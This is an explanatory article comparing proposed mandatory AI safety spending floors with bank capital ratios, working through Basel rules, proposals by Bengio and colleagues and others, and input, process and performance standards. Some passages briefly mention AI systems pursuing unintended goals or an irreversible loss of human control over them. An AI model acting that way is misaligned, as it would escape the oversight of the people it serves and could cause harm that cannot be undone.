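# Mandated AI safety spending compared with bank capital requirements

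## Bank capital ratios and proposed AI safety spending floors

A safety spending floor is a legal rule requiring an AI developer to devote at least a given share of its budget or computing power to safety. Safety here means work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or finding ways to keep it under human control. The floors would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. As of December 2026, they remain proposals.

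Bank capital requirements are the best-known legal minimum expressed as a percentage. They require banks to fund part of their business with capital, which is money that belongs to the owners and takes losses before creditors do. Writers on AI policy have borrowed from these rules. A floor on AI safety spending would also set a minimum for a single fraction, but it would count money a developer has already spent, whereas a bank's capital ratio counts money that is still there when a loss occurs.

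### How a bank's capital ratio works

A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns (its assets, mostly loans and securities) and where the money for it came from. Some of the money came from creditors, mainly depositors, and the rest came from shareholders. The shareholders' part is the bank's equity, which equals its assets minus its debts.

A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 94 has equity of 6. If borrowers default on loans worth 2, assets fall to 98 and equity falls to 4, but the bank still owes 94 and depositors lose nothing. A loss of 6 would wipe out the shareholders, and a loss of 7 would leave the bank owing 94 with only 93 to pay it. Economists call it loss absorption when a fund or a class of owners bears a loss so that it does not fall on others. It works the same way whether the loss came from a recession, a fraud or a computer failure.

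Capital is a source of funding, though people often picture it as cash in a vault. The example bank has lent or invested all 100, including the 6 from its shareholders. A stricter capital requirement changes who would lose money if those loans and investments went bad.

A government bond and a loan to a start-up do not carry the same risk, so regulators multiply each asset by a weight and add up the results. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Suppose, with simplified weights, that the bank holds 30 in government bonds at 0%, 20 in mortgages at 50% and 50 in company loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are then 0 + 10 + 50 = 60, and its capital ratio is

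capital ÷ risk-weighted assets = 6 ÷ 60 = 10%.

If the bank sold its bonds and lent the 30 to companies, its risk-weighted assets would rise to 90 and its ratio would drop to 6.7%, even though its equity had not changed. The denominator grows with the risk the bank takes, to the extent that the weights are accurate.

The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors whose members write its standards into national law. The current text of its *Risk-based capital requirements* calculates a bank's risk-weighted assets by adding weighted amounts for credit risk, market risk and operational risk. The weight for some complex securities reaches 1,250%, so a bank subject to an 8% requirement must fund them entirely with capital (8% of 1,250% is 100%). Large banks may estimate some risks with their own models if the supervisor approves,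 but the result may not fall below 72.5% of the standard method's result. In the committee's illustration, a bank's own models produce risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method produces 140, so the bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5% of 140.

Basel III, the version that followed the financial crisis of 2008, sets a minimum for each of three definitions of capital. The narrowest, common equity tier 1, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds certain other instruments that can take losses while the bank keeps operating, and total capital adds some debt that ranks behind deposits. Banks must also hold a conservation buffer of 2.5% in common equity on top of the minimums. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, published the sums of the minimums and the buffer in a table in September 2010. The amounts on the right are these percentages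 of the example bank's risk-weighted assets of 60.

| Kind of capital | Minimum | Minimum plus buffer | Amounts for the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity tier 1 | 4.5% | 7.0% | 2.7 and 4.2 |
| Tier 1 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 3.6 and 5.1 |
| Total capital | 8.0% | 10.5% | 4.8 and 6.3 |

Unlike a minimum, the buffer may be drawn down. If the example bank's only capital is its equity of 6, then 4.8 goes towards the total requirement and 1.2 remains for the buffer. That is 2% of risk-weighted assets, half a percentage point short of the full buffer. The bank can operate as usual, but under the Basel Committee's scale it must keep at least 40% of its earnings and may pay out only the rest in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. If it then loses 1 on company loans, it has equity of 5 against risk-weighted assets of 59, or about 8.5%. This is still above the minimum but near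 the bottom of the buffer, so the bank must keep all its earnings until its ratio recovers.

National authorities can add a further buffer, normally of up to 2.5%, when credit is growing dangerously fast, and can release it immediately when trouble comes. The largest banks face additional buffers. BIS's *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* explains that the post-crisis reforms also introduced a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, as a backstop. The example bank's ratio is 6% on a simple version of that measure, equity divided by total assets.

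### The spending proposals and their denominators

A frontier AI developer's scarcest resource is usually compute, or processing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research. Gan's economic model starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety, so a 25% safety floor would require the developer to move 20% of its total compute to safety from the other two uses.

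The most widely known proposal is a floor of one third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on "major tech companies and public funders" to give safety and ethical use "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget". The paper first appeared in October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The share is measured against spending on AI research and development, which excludes the cost of serving customers. A broad range of work counts towards it, including research on making models honest and on understanding their inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse, and methods for reducing bias.

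They described the sum as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. One third of a budget is half the size of the remaining two thirds, so the description fits only if part of the remainder goes to something other than capabilities.

The one-third call is an appeal that its signatories did not ask legislators to enforce, so citing the paper in support of a statutory floor goes beyond what it proposes. They asked governments to mandate other measures. Insurance Journal's report on the first version highlighted legal liability for harms that developers could have foreseen and prevented. The *Science* version adds access for outside auditors and a duty on developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

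OpenAI made a different kind of pledge in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but Fortune (2024) reports that the team never received it. The phrase "to date" limits the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute then grows fourfold, 20% of the old amount is 5% of the new one.

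Another proposal uses total spending as the denominator. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that companies could commit to spending "at least 20 percent of their budgets" on making their systems safer. They listed this as a voluntary step, separate from the powers they wanted a regulator to have.

Proposals for a compulsory share came later. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of policy ideas from the AI Futures Project, proposes that the US government require developers to put a minimum fraction of their compute, 25% in its main example, into safety research whose results they publish. The requirement is part of a larger plan to slow the development of stronger models. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous forum user ptd (2026), calls for the same percentage once models reach a set score on the Epoch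 Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. This could happen through company promises or government pressure, and the share would rise with later models. That makes the requirement somewhat like a risk weight, because it grows with a rough measure of danger.

Safety spending floors set as a share of the research budget, of all spending or of compute can impose very different requirements. A hypothetical developer spends $12 billion a year: $5 billion on compute for research, $1 billion on researchers' pay, $4 billion on compute for customers and $2 billion on everything else. If customer demand doubles, compute for customers rises to $8 billion and total spending to $16 billion, while research spending stays the same. The table treats OpenAI's promise as a fixed yearly amount set before this growth.

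| Denominator | Share | Who suggested it | Required at first | Required after demand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and development budget | one third | Bengio and colleagues | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total budget | 20% | Anderljung and Korinek | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| All current compute | 25% | AI Futures Project | $2.25 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Compute secured by the date of the pledge | 20% | OpenAI | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

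Here, requiring a quarter of compute is stricter than requiring a third of the research budget. After demand doubles, a quarter of compute equals 65% of the developer's spending on research compute, unless the developer takes chips away from customers. The gap between the two rules would be narrower for a firm with few customers. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

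The rules also differ in what counts toward them. A developer could satisfy a budget rule by hiring researchers and giving them hardly any chips, but salaries would not count toward a compute rule.

Even a floor on "all compute" has to specify whether idle chips count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their chips, including a category for idle ones, such as spares, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. In the paper's illustration, 7% of chips are idle. A 25% floor would then require 25 of every 100 chips if idle chips count, and about 23 if they don't.

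### The law in December 2026

No known law or bill requires AI developers to devote a set share of their budget or compute to safety, and legislators have so far chosen other measures.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) centres on disclosure, and the state is still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Companies could use disclosures under the act to report what share they spend on safety, without the act setting a required share. Dean and Larsen want companies to start by reporting their compute use in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later to report it through a channel with real penalties for false figures.

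Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill in September 2026. It would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role, according to two Senate aides cited in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft contains a duty of care and a power to stop unsafe models, and that it would override state AI laws. In June, the frontier developer Anthropic had asked Congress for compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models and for authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026).

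The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a House bill from the office of Rep. Sherman, is based on the same complaint as the spending proposals, that almost nobody pays for the research that matters, but it would have taxpayers fund the work. Its premise is that Silicon Valley's owners have no interest in funding research on AI systems that develop ambitions of their own, so government must do it.

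A regulator might try to impose a floor without new legislation, but its legal authority to do so looks weak. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require developers to slow down, though it acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A commenter on the project's post objected that agencies have only the powers that existing statutes give them, and that no statute explicitly mentions the allocation of compute. A blog comment has no legal authority, but a lawyer for the first regulated company would raise the same question.

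### Input, process and performance standards

Regulators can apply a safety rule at different points between a firm's spending and the harm it might do. An input standard specifies the resources a firm must use, whatever the results. A process standard, also known as management-based regulation, specifies how a firm must plan for and manage a risk. A performance standard specifies the result a firm must reach or avoid and leaves the means to the firm.

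The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the one-third call, complained to reporters in 2023 that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies. A sandwich shop can also illustrate three kinds of standard. An input standard would require the shop to spend at least 3% of its sales on cleaning, which it could do by buying expensive soap without making its food safer. A process standard would require the owner to write down where food might spoil, check the refrigerators on a schedule and keep a record. A performance standard would forbid the shop to sell any sandwich with more than a set amount of harmful bacteria.

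A safety spending floor is an input standard. The published frameworks under SB 53 belong with process standards, and a ceiling on the risk a developer may create would be a performance standard. Bank capital requirements are harder to classify. A bank doesn't have to make any particular expenditure and can choose its own loans, but it must keep its balance sheet in a certain condition at all times, and that condition itself protects depositors.

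### Who makes the comparison with banks

Bengio and colleagues do not base their call for a one-third spending share for AI safety on bank capital rules. They mention financial systems once, alongside pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy, as fields in which government oversight reduces risk. Writers who do cite capital rules mostly want something other than a spending share.

*Alignment vs. capitalization* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that regulators cannot control everything a bank does, so most countries also make banks hold a good deal of capital, which gives shareholders a selfish reason to rein in excessive risk. The post suggests creating a similar incentive for AI systems themselves by having each hold some wealth, in a form it cared about, so that it would have something to lose. Whether an AI system would respond to such a stake as a shareholder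 does is unknown, and evidence from banking cannot settle the question.

Chatwell, who used to work in banking, proposes that AI developers themselves hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models pursue goals nobody intended. Replying to critics, he grants that the gravest harms would not be financial, but he argues that the financial side is tangible, that policymakers can reach it, and that it may be their only way to put pressure on developers. He also thinks that banks got their capital rules after competition had pushed risk-taking out of control, and that competition is pushing the leading AI developers the same way.

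Other writers borrow only the way bank capital requirements scale with risk. A developer's safeguards would tighten automatically as its models grew more capable, much as a bank needs more capital when it holds riskier assets.

A spending floor could have some of the advantages these writers see in capital ratios. It would give regulators a number to check, and it would apply equally to rivals, so no company would have to fear falling behind because it alone paid for safety. But it would not provide a cushion against losses. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends its $2 billion on safety research and one of its models still causes $3 billion of damage. The research may have made the accident less likely or less severe, but none of that money is left to pay the victims. The example bank, after losing 3 of its 6 in equity, still has 97 in assets to repay the 94 it owes.

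## Decide what the rule must guarantee

The drafter of a rule should work out what it would achieve if every firm obeyed it honestly before asking how firms might evade it. A bank that meets its capital ratio can bear losses up to a known size. A safety spending floor would ensure that a developer devotes a known share of its resources to safety, but the size of the harm the developer may cause would still be unknown.

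### What a capital ratio establishes

If the example bank, with its equity of 6, loses 4, it keeps equity of 2 and can still pay its creditors in full. If it loses 8, it has only 92 to pay debts of 94, and the creditors lose 2. In general,

loss to creditors = loss − equity, or zero if equity is larger.

This formula doesn't include the cause of the loss, so a supervisor doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong. They still have to judge how large a loss to prepare for, because the example bank is protected only against losses of up to 6.

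The legal minimum guarantees less protection against losses than the example bank's equity of 6 provides. With risk-weighted assets of 60, a bank that just meets the 8% requirement can absorb losses of at most 4.8. But a bank usually breaches the requirement before its creditors lose money. After losing 4 on company loans, the example bank has equity of 2 against risk-weighted assets of 56, a ratio of 3.6%. It is breaking the rule but can still repay everyone, which gives supervisors a chance to step in.

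All this assumes that the accounts value the assets correctly. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had unacknowledged losses of more than 8% of its assets. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) points out that these losses exceeded the bank's equity, so it was already insolvent.

A bank can also fail without a large initial loss if its depositors rush to withdraw their money and it has to sell assets cheaply. If such runs on sound banks were common, equity would protect creditors less than the arithmetic suggests. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examines the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Before federal deposit insurance, runs often preceded a failure, but the assets of failed banks fetched on average 52% of their book value. If failure itself destroyed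 no value, runs on weak but solvent banks can account for less than 8% of those failures. If failure destroyed 20% of a bank's value, the figure is 22%. Most of the failed banks had already lost more than their equity.

### Capital is not cash set aside

Capital is a source of a bank's funding, whereas reserves are cash and central bank deposits that the bank owns. Politicians and journalists often describe capital as money that a bank must put away. At a Senate hearing in December 2023, Senator Tim Scott said that proposed rules would mean "more capital on the sidelines" and fewer dollars to lend. Admati and Hellwig call this view nonsensical because it confuses capital with reserves.

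In their example, a bank has $97 billion in deposits and $3 billion in equity, and keeps $15 billion in cash. If it loses $4 billion on its loans, it has $96 billion in assets and owes $97 billion, so it is insolvent despite its cash. If it had instead raised $85 billion from depositors and $15 billion from shareholders, the same loss would leave it with $11 billion of equity. Cash helps a bank pay depositors who want their money today, but doesn't make up for a loss.

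The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* compares equity with a down payment on a house. A buyer's $30,000 down payment goes into the house rather than being set aside. If the house loses $20,000 in value, the buyer bears the loss and the lender is still covered.

The mistaken belief that capital requirements take money out of a bank's business makes them look more like spending floors than they are. A bank can meet a higher capital requirement by selling new shares and lending out the proceeds, but a developer that moves chips to safety research can't use the same chips to train a stronger model or serve customers.

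Bankers object that equity is an expensive way to raise money. Admati and Hellwig answer that much of the extra cost falls on banks but not on society as a whole. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, and government guarantees let banks borrow cheaply, so debt saves banks money partly at the public's expense. A spending floor does have a cost to society, because it uses researchers and chips that could have done other work.

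### Three routes to a 25% share

Suppose a developer spends 9 units on capability research and 1 on safety, and a new rule requires safety to make up 25% of the total. The developer could reach 25% by raising safety spending to 3 (3 ÷ 12) or by cutting capability spending to 3 (1 ÷ 4). It could also relabel 1.5 units of capability spending as safety (2.5 ÷ 10) without changing any of the work.

A simple formula shows how much the results can differ:

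expected harm = h(c) × (1 − q)^s.

Here c is capability spending, and h(c) is the hazard of the activity, meaning the harm expected without any safety work. The amount of real safety work is s, and q is its quality, meaning the fraction of the remaining harm that each unit removes. For illustration, the table assumes that the hazard equals capability spending. It shows the expected harm if each unit of safety work removes 10% or 50% of the remaining harm.

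| Developer's choice | Real capability spending | Real safety spending | Reported safety share | Harm if q = 10% | Harm if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 9 | 1 | 10% | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Raise safety | 9 | 3 | 25% | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Cut capability | 3 | 1 | 25% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Relabel | 9 | 1 | 25% | 8.1 | 4.5 |

Relabelling spending doesn't change the expected harm. Of the other two routes, cutting capability spending is far better if the safety work is weak, and raising safety spending is somewhat better if it is strong. A developer that actually moved 1.5 from capability to safety would report the same figures as the one that relabelled, 7.5 for capability and 2.5 for safety, but its expected harm would be 5.8 with weak safety work or 1.3 with strong.

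A 25% share requires safety spending to be a third of capability spending, so expected harm equals h(c) × (1 − q)^(c/3). The rule doesn't determine capability spending c, the quality of safety work q or the hazard h, so a developer may become more dangerous as it grows even if it keeps the ratio constant. If the developer in the second row doubles its capability budget to 18 and its safety budget to 6, expected harm rises from 6.6 to 9.6 with weak safety work and falls from 1.1 to 0.3 with strong work.

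Economists who study growth and catastrophe have met the same problem for a whole economy. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a forum post, examines a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the risk of catastrophe is proportional to C^ε ÷ H^β, where C is the production of consumer goods and H is the production of safety. Doubling both C and H keeps their ratio constant but multiplies the risk by 2^(ε−β). The risk rises by 41% if ε is 1.5 and β is 1, and falls by 29% if those values are swapped. The post calls the equation a vast simplification, and nobody has measured these exponents for AI.

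Safety may also become more expensive as AI models improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) includes this effect in a mathematical model of competing developers. A parameter θ sets how strongly better performance reduces the safety gained from a given amount of compute. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves that safety, so a developer could keep spending the same amount and still become less safe.

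Successful safety projects don't always reduce danger either. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that a researcher can improve a model's score on a safety test by making the whole model more capable. A more capable model may be dangerous in new ways. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report what their work adds to capabilities as well as to safety. In the formula, some work counted in s also raises h.

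*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two rules in a simulation of a developer approaching superhuman AI. The first, modelled on the AI Futures Project's proposal, sets minimum shares of compute for safety and for customers. With safety at 25%, capability research gets 7.7%. The second moves compute from customers to safety and leaves capability research at 50%. If safety research achieves nothing, the first rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the second leaves it unchanged.

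The increase occurs because the first rule delays the simulated developer by a year but doesn't lower the final level of ability it reaches, so each model along the way can do harm for longer. The table above leaves this out because it counts less capability spending as less hazard. When safety research does work, the first rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points across ten versions of the assumed safety technology, with the rule adjusted to each.

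Another simulation suggests that the share of compute given to safety may be a poor measure of risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing each other. Requiring each to give 25% of its compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. Having all three do capability research at the same slower pace lowers it to 4.1%, with safety still at only 5% of compute. The 4.1% figure assumes that safety research is productive, so that the extra months reduce the risk. Gan takes the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters give much lower figures.

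### What remains after the money is spent

Equity is a stock, so it can be measured on a given day and remains until something reduces it. If the example bank breaks even for a year and pays no dividends, it will still have its equity of 6 at the end. Safety spending is a flow, so a developer that spends 3 this year must find another 3 next year.

However, safety spending can produce knowledge, which is also a stock. In Gan's model, this knowledge lowers the hazard of every later AI model. With values chosen to match the AI Futures Project's judgments, a year of research at 5% of compute cuts later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. Returns diminish, so raising the share from 5% to 25% makes knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast.

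Knowledge has some advantages over equity. An accident doesn't use it up, and if developers publish it, their rivals become safer too. But it may lose its value when new models work differently from the ones researchers studied. A spending floor also measures spending rather than the knowledge it produces. Two developers may both report spending 25% this year when one has five years of useful results and the other has just hired its first safety team.

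Safety knowledge and equity also protect people differently. Knowledge can prevent an accident or make it less severe, while equity only changes who bears a loss that has already happened.

### Owners' own money at risk

Capital may also prevent losses, because it gives the owners a reason to avoid them. Suppose a bank can make a bet that gains 5 or loses 7 with equal probability. On average the bet loses 1. But if the owners have equity of only 1, they stand to gain 5 or lose 1, because they aren't liable for the bank's debts. The bet is worth 2 to them on average, and the creditors bear the rest of the loss. If the owners have equity of 6, they stand to gain 5 or lose 6. The bet then loses them 0.5 on average, so they have a selfish reason to turn it down.

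A spending floor has no such effect. Once a developer has paid for safety research, the money is gone whether its models cause harm or not, so the payment gives the owners no further reason to be careful.

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) tests whether capital actually makes banking crises less likely. It assembles balance sheets for the banking systems of 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2015 and measures capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. It estimates how well this ratio predicted the start of a systemic crisis, a period in which much of the banking system failed or needed a government rescue. The estimates account for recent growth in lending and lasting differences between countries.

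They found no sign that higher capital went with fewer crises. In the full sample, where the average probability of a crisis was about 5%, a capital ratio 2 percentage points higher went with a probability 0.34 percentage points higher. They also scored how well different measures predicted crises, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the years after the Second World War, lending growth scored 0.74. Adding the capital ratio left it at 0.74, but adding the share of banks' debt that did not come from deposits raised it to 0.84.

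Banks that take more risk may also have more capital, because investors or supervisors insist on it, and this could hide a benefit of capital. Jordà and colleagues tried to correct for this by controlling for house prices, bank share returns and economic volatility. They also ran a test that used only the differences in capital that past profits could explain. In that test they found signs that capital reduced crises, but the effect was too weak to distinguish from zero.

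Capital did matter once a crisis had begun. The study compared 210 recessions, some with financial crises. Five years after a crisis, income per person was about 9% lower than after an ordinary recession if banks had entered the crisis with below-average capital, and about 3% lower if they had entered it with above-average capital. Banks with more capital resumed lending sooner, which may explain much of the difference.

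These results support the view that capital works as a cushion, but they give little support to the idea that putting owners' money at risk prevents crises. Jordà and colleagues suggest that bankers and investors become too optimistic during lending booms. Owners won't avoid a danger they don't see, even if they have a lot to lose.

The evidence from individual banks is more favourable. Correia and colleagues found that higher capital predicted a lower chance of failure, and that weak banks' accounts helped forecast waves of failures. Capital may protect a bank better against its own bad luck than against a shock that hits all banks at once. But the bank-level finding doesn't show that capital makes owners careful, because a bank with more capital would fail less often even if it took the same risks.

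This is a reason to doubt that a large financial stake would be enough to prevent an AI disaster. The owners of AI developers can also be too optimistic, and unlike bank owners, they don't have a century and a half of failures to learn from.

### Harm that money cannot absorb

A bank's creditors know what they are owed. The example bank's debts add up to 94, so anyone can calculate whether a given loss would leave enough to pay them. The people an AI system might harm have no such amount set in advance, and no amount of money could compensate for some harms.

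Money can make up for some of the damage. If an AI agent empties a company's bank account or shuts down a factory for a week, a large enough fund could restore most of what the victims lost. If a system contributes to someone's death, a court can award money to the family, but the payment doesn't undo the harm. It is even harder to imagine compensating for damage spread thinly over a whole society, such as the weakening of a shared understanding of reality, which Bengio and colleagues list among the risks. They also warn of an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, ending in mass death or in human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

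Supporters of spending floors therefore have a good answer to the complaint that floors absorb no losses. Only prevention is useful against irreversible harm, however large the capital cushion. Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and they think more research could make progress because many of the problems have been studied so little. If they are right, the first additional billions could be unusually productive.

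But the need to prevent harm doesn't show that spending a fixed share on safety would prevent it. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time. The argument for prevention also applies to any other measure that prevents harm, such as delaying a dangerous model or refusing to release it.

Whoever drafts a spending floor therefore has to decide whether slowing down should count as compliance. If the aim is more safety research, the rule could require a minimum amount as well as a minimum share. Requiring at least 3 units as well as 25% would stop the developer in the example from complying only by cutting its capability budget. If the aim is less danger, that cut may be the better outcome, and a limit on the pace of capability research would pursue it more directly.

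## Choose whether to regulate inputs, processes or results

Once drafters know what a law to prevent AI disasters should guarantee, they must decide whether to regulate how much developers spend on safety, how they manage risks or how much danger they may create. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have faced similar choices for decades, and researchers have studied some of the results.

### Planning, action and output

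*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output stages. Outputs include harm to other people as well as the goods the firm sells. Management-based rules, which are process standards, apply to the planning stage. Technology-based rules apply to the acting stage and specify equipment or steps. Performance standards apply to the outputs.

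American meat plants work under a process standard that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Each plant must list what could contaminate its food at every stage of processing and find the points where it can control those hazards. It must set a limit for each point and write down what it will do if something goes over the limit. The plant chooses the limits and the equipment. Inspectors may read its plan and records and take their own samples.

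Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best kind of rule depends on how alike the firms are and how cheaply the regulator can measure the harm they do. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can find a method that works and require every firm to use it. If the regulator can measure the harm, it can set a limit and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it.

| | Harm is cheap to measure | Harm is hard to measure |
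|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and technology is stable | Technology or performance standard | Technology standard |
| Firms differ or technology keeps changing | Performance standard | Process standard |

The argument for a process standard is that firms usually understand their own operations better than the regulator does, but have too little reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. The rule therefore has to require them to look for dangers and act on what they find.

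A rule that covers only the second step can backfire. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The exercise is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will carry it out if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The average value becomes

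10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000,

and the firm would rather not look. An AI developer that had to fix every danger its tests revealed, but could decide how much to test, would be in the same position.

### Where spending floors and capital ratios fit

A safety spending floor applies to a firm's resources before the firm acts, and it is less specific than a technology mandate. A technology mandate might require every developer to run a particular program that watches its models for suspicious behaviour. Under a floor, one developer could spend the money on monitoring and another on studying how its models work inside. The rule would therefore suit different kinds of developers, and it wouldn't go out of date when methods changed. But the regulator wouldn't know what the money would buy, whereas it would know roughly what a tested technology does if it required one.

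A spending floor doesn't require a developer to plan, either. The developer could spend the full amount without ever listing the ways its models might cause harm.

Rules on inputs work well when the input predicts the output. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can calculate from the fuel a plant burns without putting a detector in the chimney. A regulator can't calculate harm from AI safety spending in the same way, because the effect of the spending depends heavily on how good the work is.

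The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on the regulation of high-hazard industries, instead sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one component or cause of a problem or the problem as a whole. A spending floor and a rule requiring a safety management system both require a means and address the whole problem, and both leave the firm to identify the specific dangers. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management rules with narrower rules on particular sources of risk, which suggests that a spending floor would also need narrower rules alongside it.

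Bank capital requirements fit none of the three stages neatly. They resemble a performance standard, because a bank can raise its capital ratio by selling shares, keeping its profits or moving into safer assets. But the public wants depositors and taxpayers not to pay for the bank's losses, and a ratio of 10% is a means to that result. Equity is also a resource, though the bank doesn't use it up in its daily work as a factory uses up filters. The system also includes some process regulation, since a large bank needs its supervisor's approval before using its own models to estimate risk.

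The more basic reason for the poor fit is that Coglianese and Lazer's framework ends with the output, while loss absorption begins after a loss occurs. A drafter who wants loss absorption would have to add a separate requirement, because changing the point at which prevention is regulated can't provide it.

### The appeal and limits of performance standards

The obvious rule for reducing harm is one that limits it directly. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, summarise a Harvard workshop at which officials from a dozen government agencies met researchers to discuss such rules. The participants thought the main advantages were that firms can look for the cheapest way to reach the required result and that the rule can stay in place when technology changes or new hazards appear. Several thought these performance standards were better than design standards in the vast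 majority of situations.

They had little evidence for this. The organisers asked the participants and an international mailing list for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule, and searched the academic literature, but found none.

The choice depends heavily on how precisely the regulator can describe the result. A regulator could require railroads to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can measure three feet, but that distance may be wrong for a dry hillside. The looser rule covers every hillside, but the railroad can't be sure what the inspector will accept. AI developers would face the same uncertainty under a law against "unreasonable risk", while a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities might be the wrong limit for some systems.

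A firm can also pass a regulator's test while defeating the test's purpose. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Cary Coglianese, *The Regulatory Review*, 2017) describes how Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

That was fraud, but honest firms can miss a rule's purpose too. American regulators once required containers for medicines and dangerous household products to resist children. Manufacturers complied, but many adults found the new containers so hard to open that they left them open, which put children at greater risk of poisoning. The first air bag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed the test endangered children and smaller adults, and the government had to write a better standard.

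Coglianese accepts that any kind of rule can go wrong in these ways, but he thinks performance standards may be more prone to it because they focus a firm's attention on a narrow goal. The same objection could be made to a required spending share, which gives the firm a single number to reach and is a less direct measure of public safety than a crash test.

Results are even harder to measure when disasters are rare. A regulator can continuously monitor a smokestack's emissions, but no one can measure meltdowns that haven't happened, so someone has to predict them with a model. The workshop participants pointed out that such models can't cover every scenario and depend on assumptions, such as how people react to a fire alarm. One worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm, without lying, interprets its own data in a way that makes its plans look safe. As models get more complicated,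 fewer outsiders can correct them.

Others at the workshop defended formal risk estimates. They argued that agencies face uncertainty whether or not they calculate risk, and that calculating it at least makes them state their assumptions. One argument was that prescriptive rules can be a "fig leaf", because nobody may have examined how much safety they provide. This criticism applies strongly to spending floors.

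The workshop also produced an argument for prescriptive rules. When the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well, the regulator may do best to require that technology. AI's risk is high, but Bengio and colleagues, who made the one-third call, describe many of the technical problems as unsolved, so a regulator has no proven technology to require.

### Evidence that planning rules can work

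In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted process standards that required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested these laws by using the differences between states to compare just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. The study looked at how much each plant's toxic releases changed, how many chemicals the plant reported and whether it took steps to prevent pollution.

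Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases more than other plants did and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. In an earlier version of the research, the estimated additional cut was nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar unregulated plants, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

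The result is striking because at least one of these laws, in Massachusetts, only required large users of toxic chemicals to write a plan, not to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of plants there reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Some of these projects presumably saved the plants money, and the law made managers look for savings they hadn't thought worth looking for.

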